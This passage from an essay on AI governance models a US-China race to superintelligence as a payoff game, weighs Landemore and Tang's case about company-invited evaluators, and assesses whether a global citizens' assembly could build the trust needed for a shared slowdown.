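If the country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing. Slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds. The country therefore needs confidence that its rival will slow down more than it needs a world government to punish cheats. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators cannot give a rival government that confidence when the companies invite them and set the thresholds they use.

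The argument depends on racing alone being worth only 3. If it were worth 5, the country would do better to race whatever it expected the other to do, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Trump seems to see it that way. He told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". An assembly that persuaded his government to trust China would still have to persuade it that winning alone is worth less than a shared slowdown.

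Citizens' assemblies have sometimes influenced difficult decisions. An Irish assembly recommended legalising abortion, and voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, the government and parliament weakened or dropped many of the climate proposals made by an assembly of 150 citizens. A global assembly chosen by lottery would include few people who have been wrongly arrested or who label data for a living, so it might not satisfy critics who want affected people to decide. Extinction-risk campaigners might doubt that it could finish in time. The Irish assembly reported to a parliament that could call a referendum, but a global one would depend on the US and Chinese governments to act on its advice.
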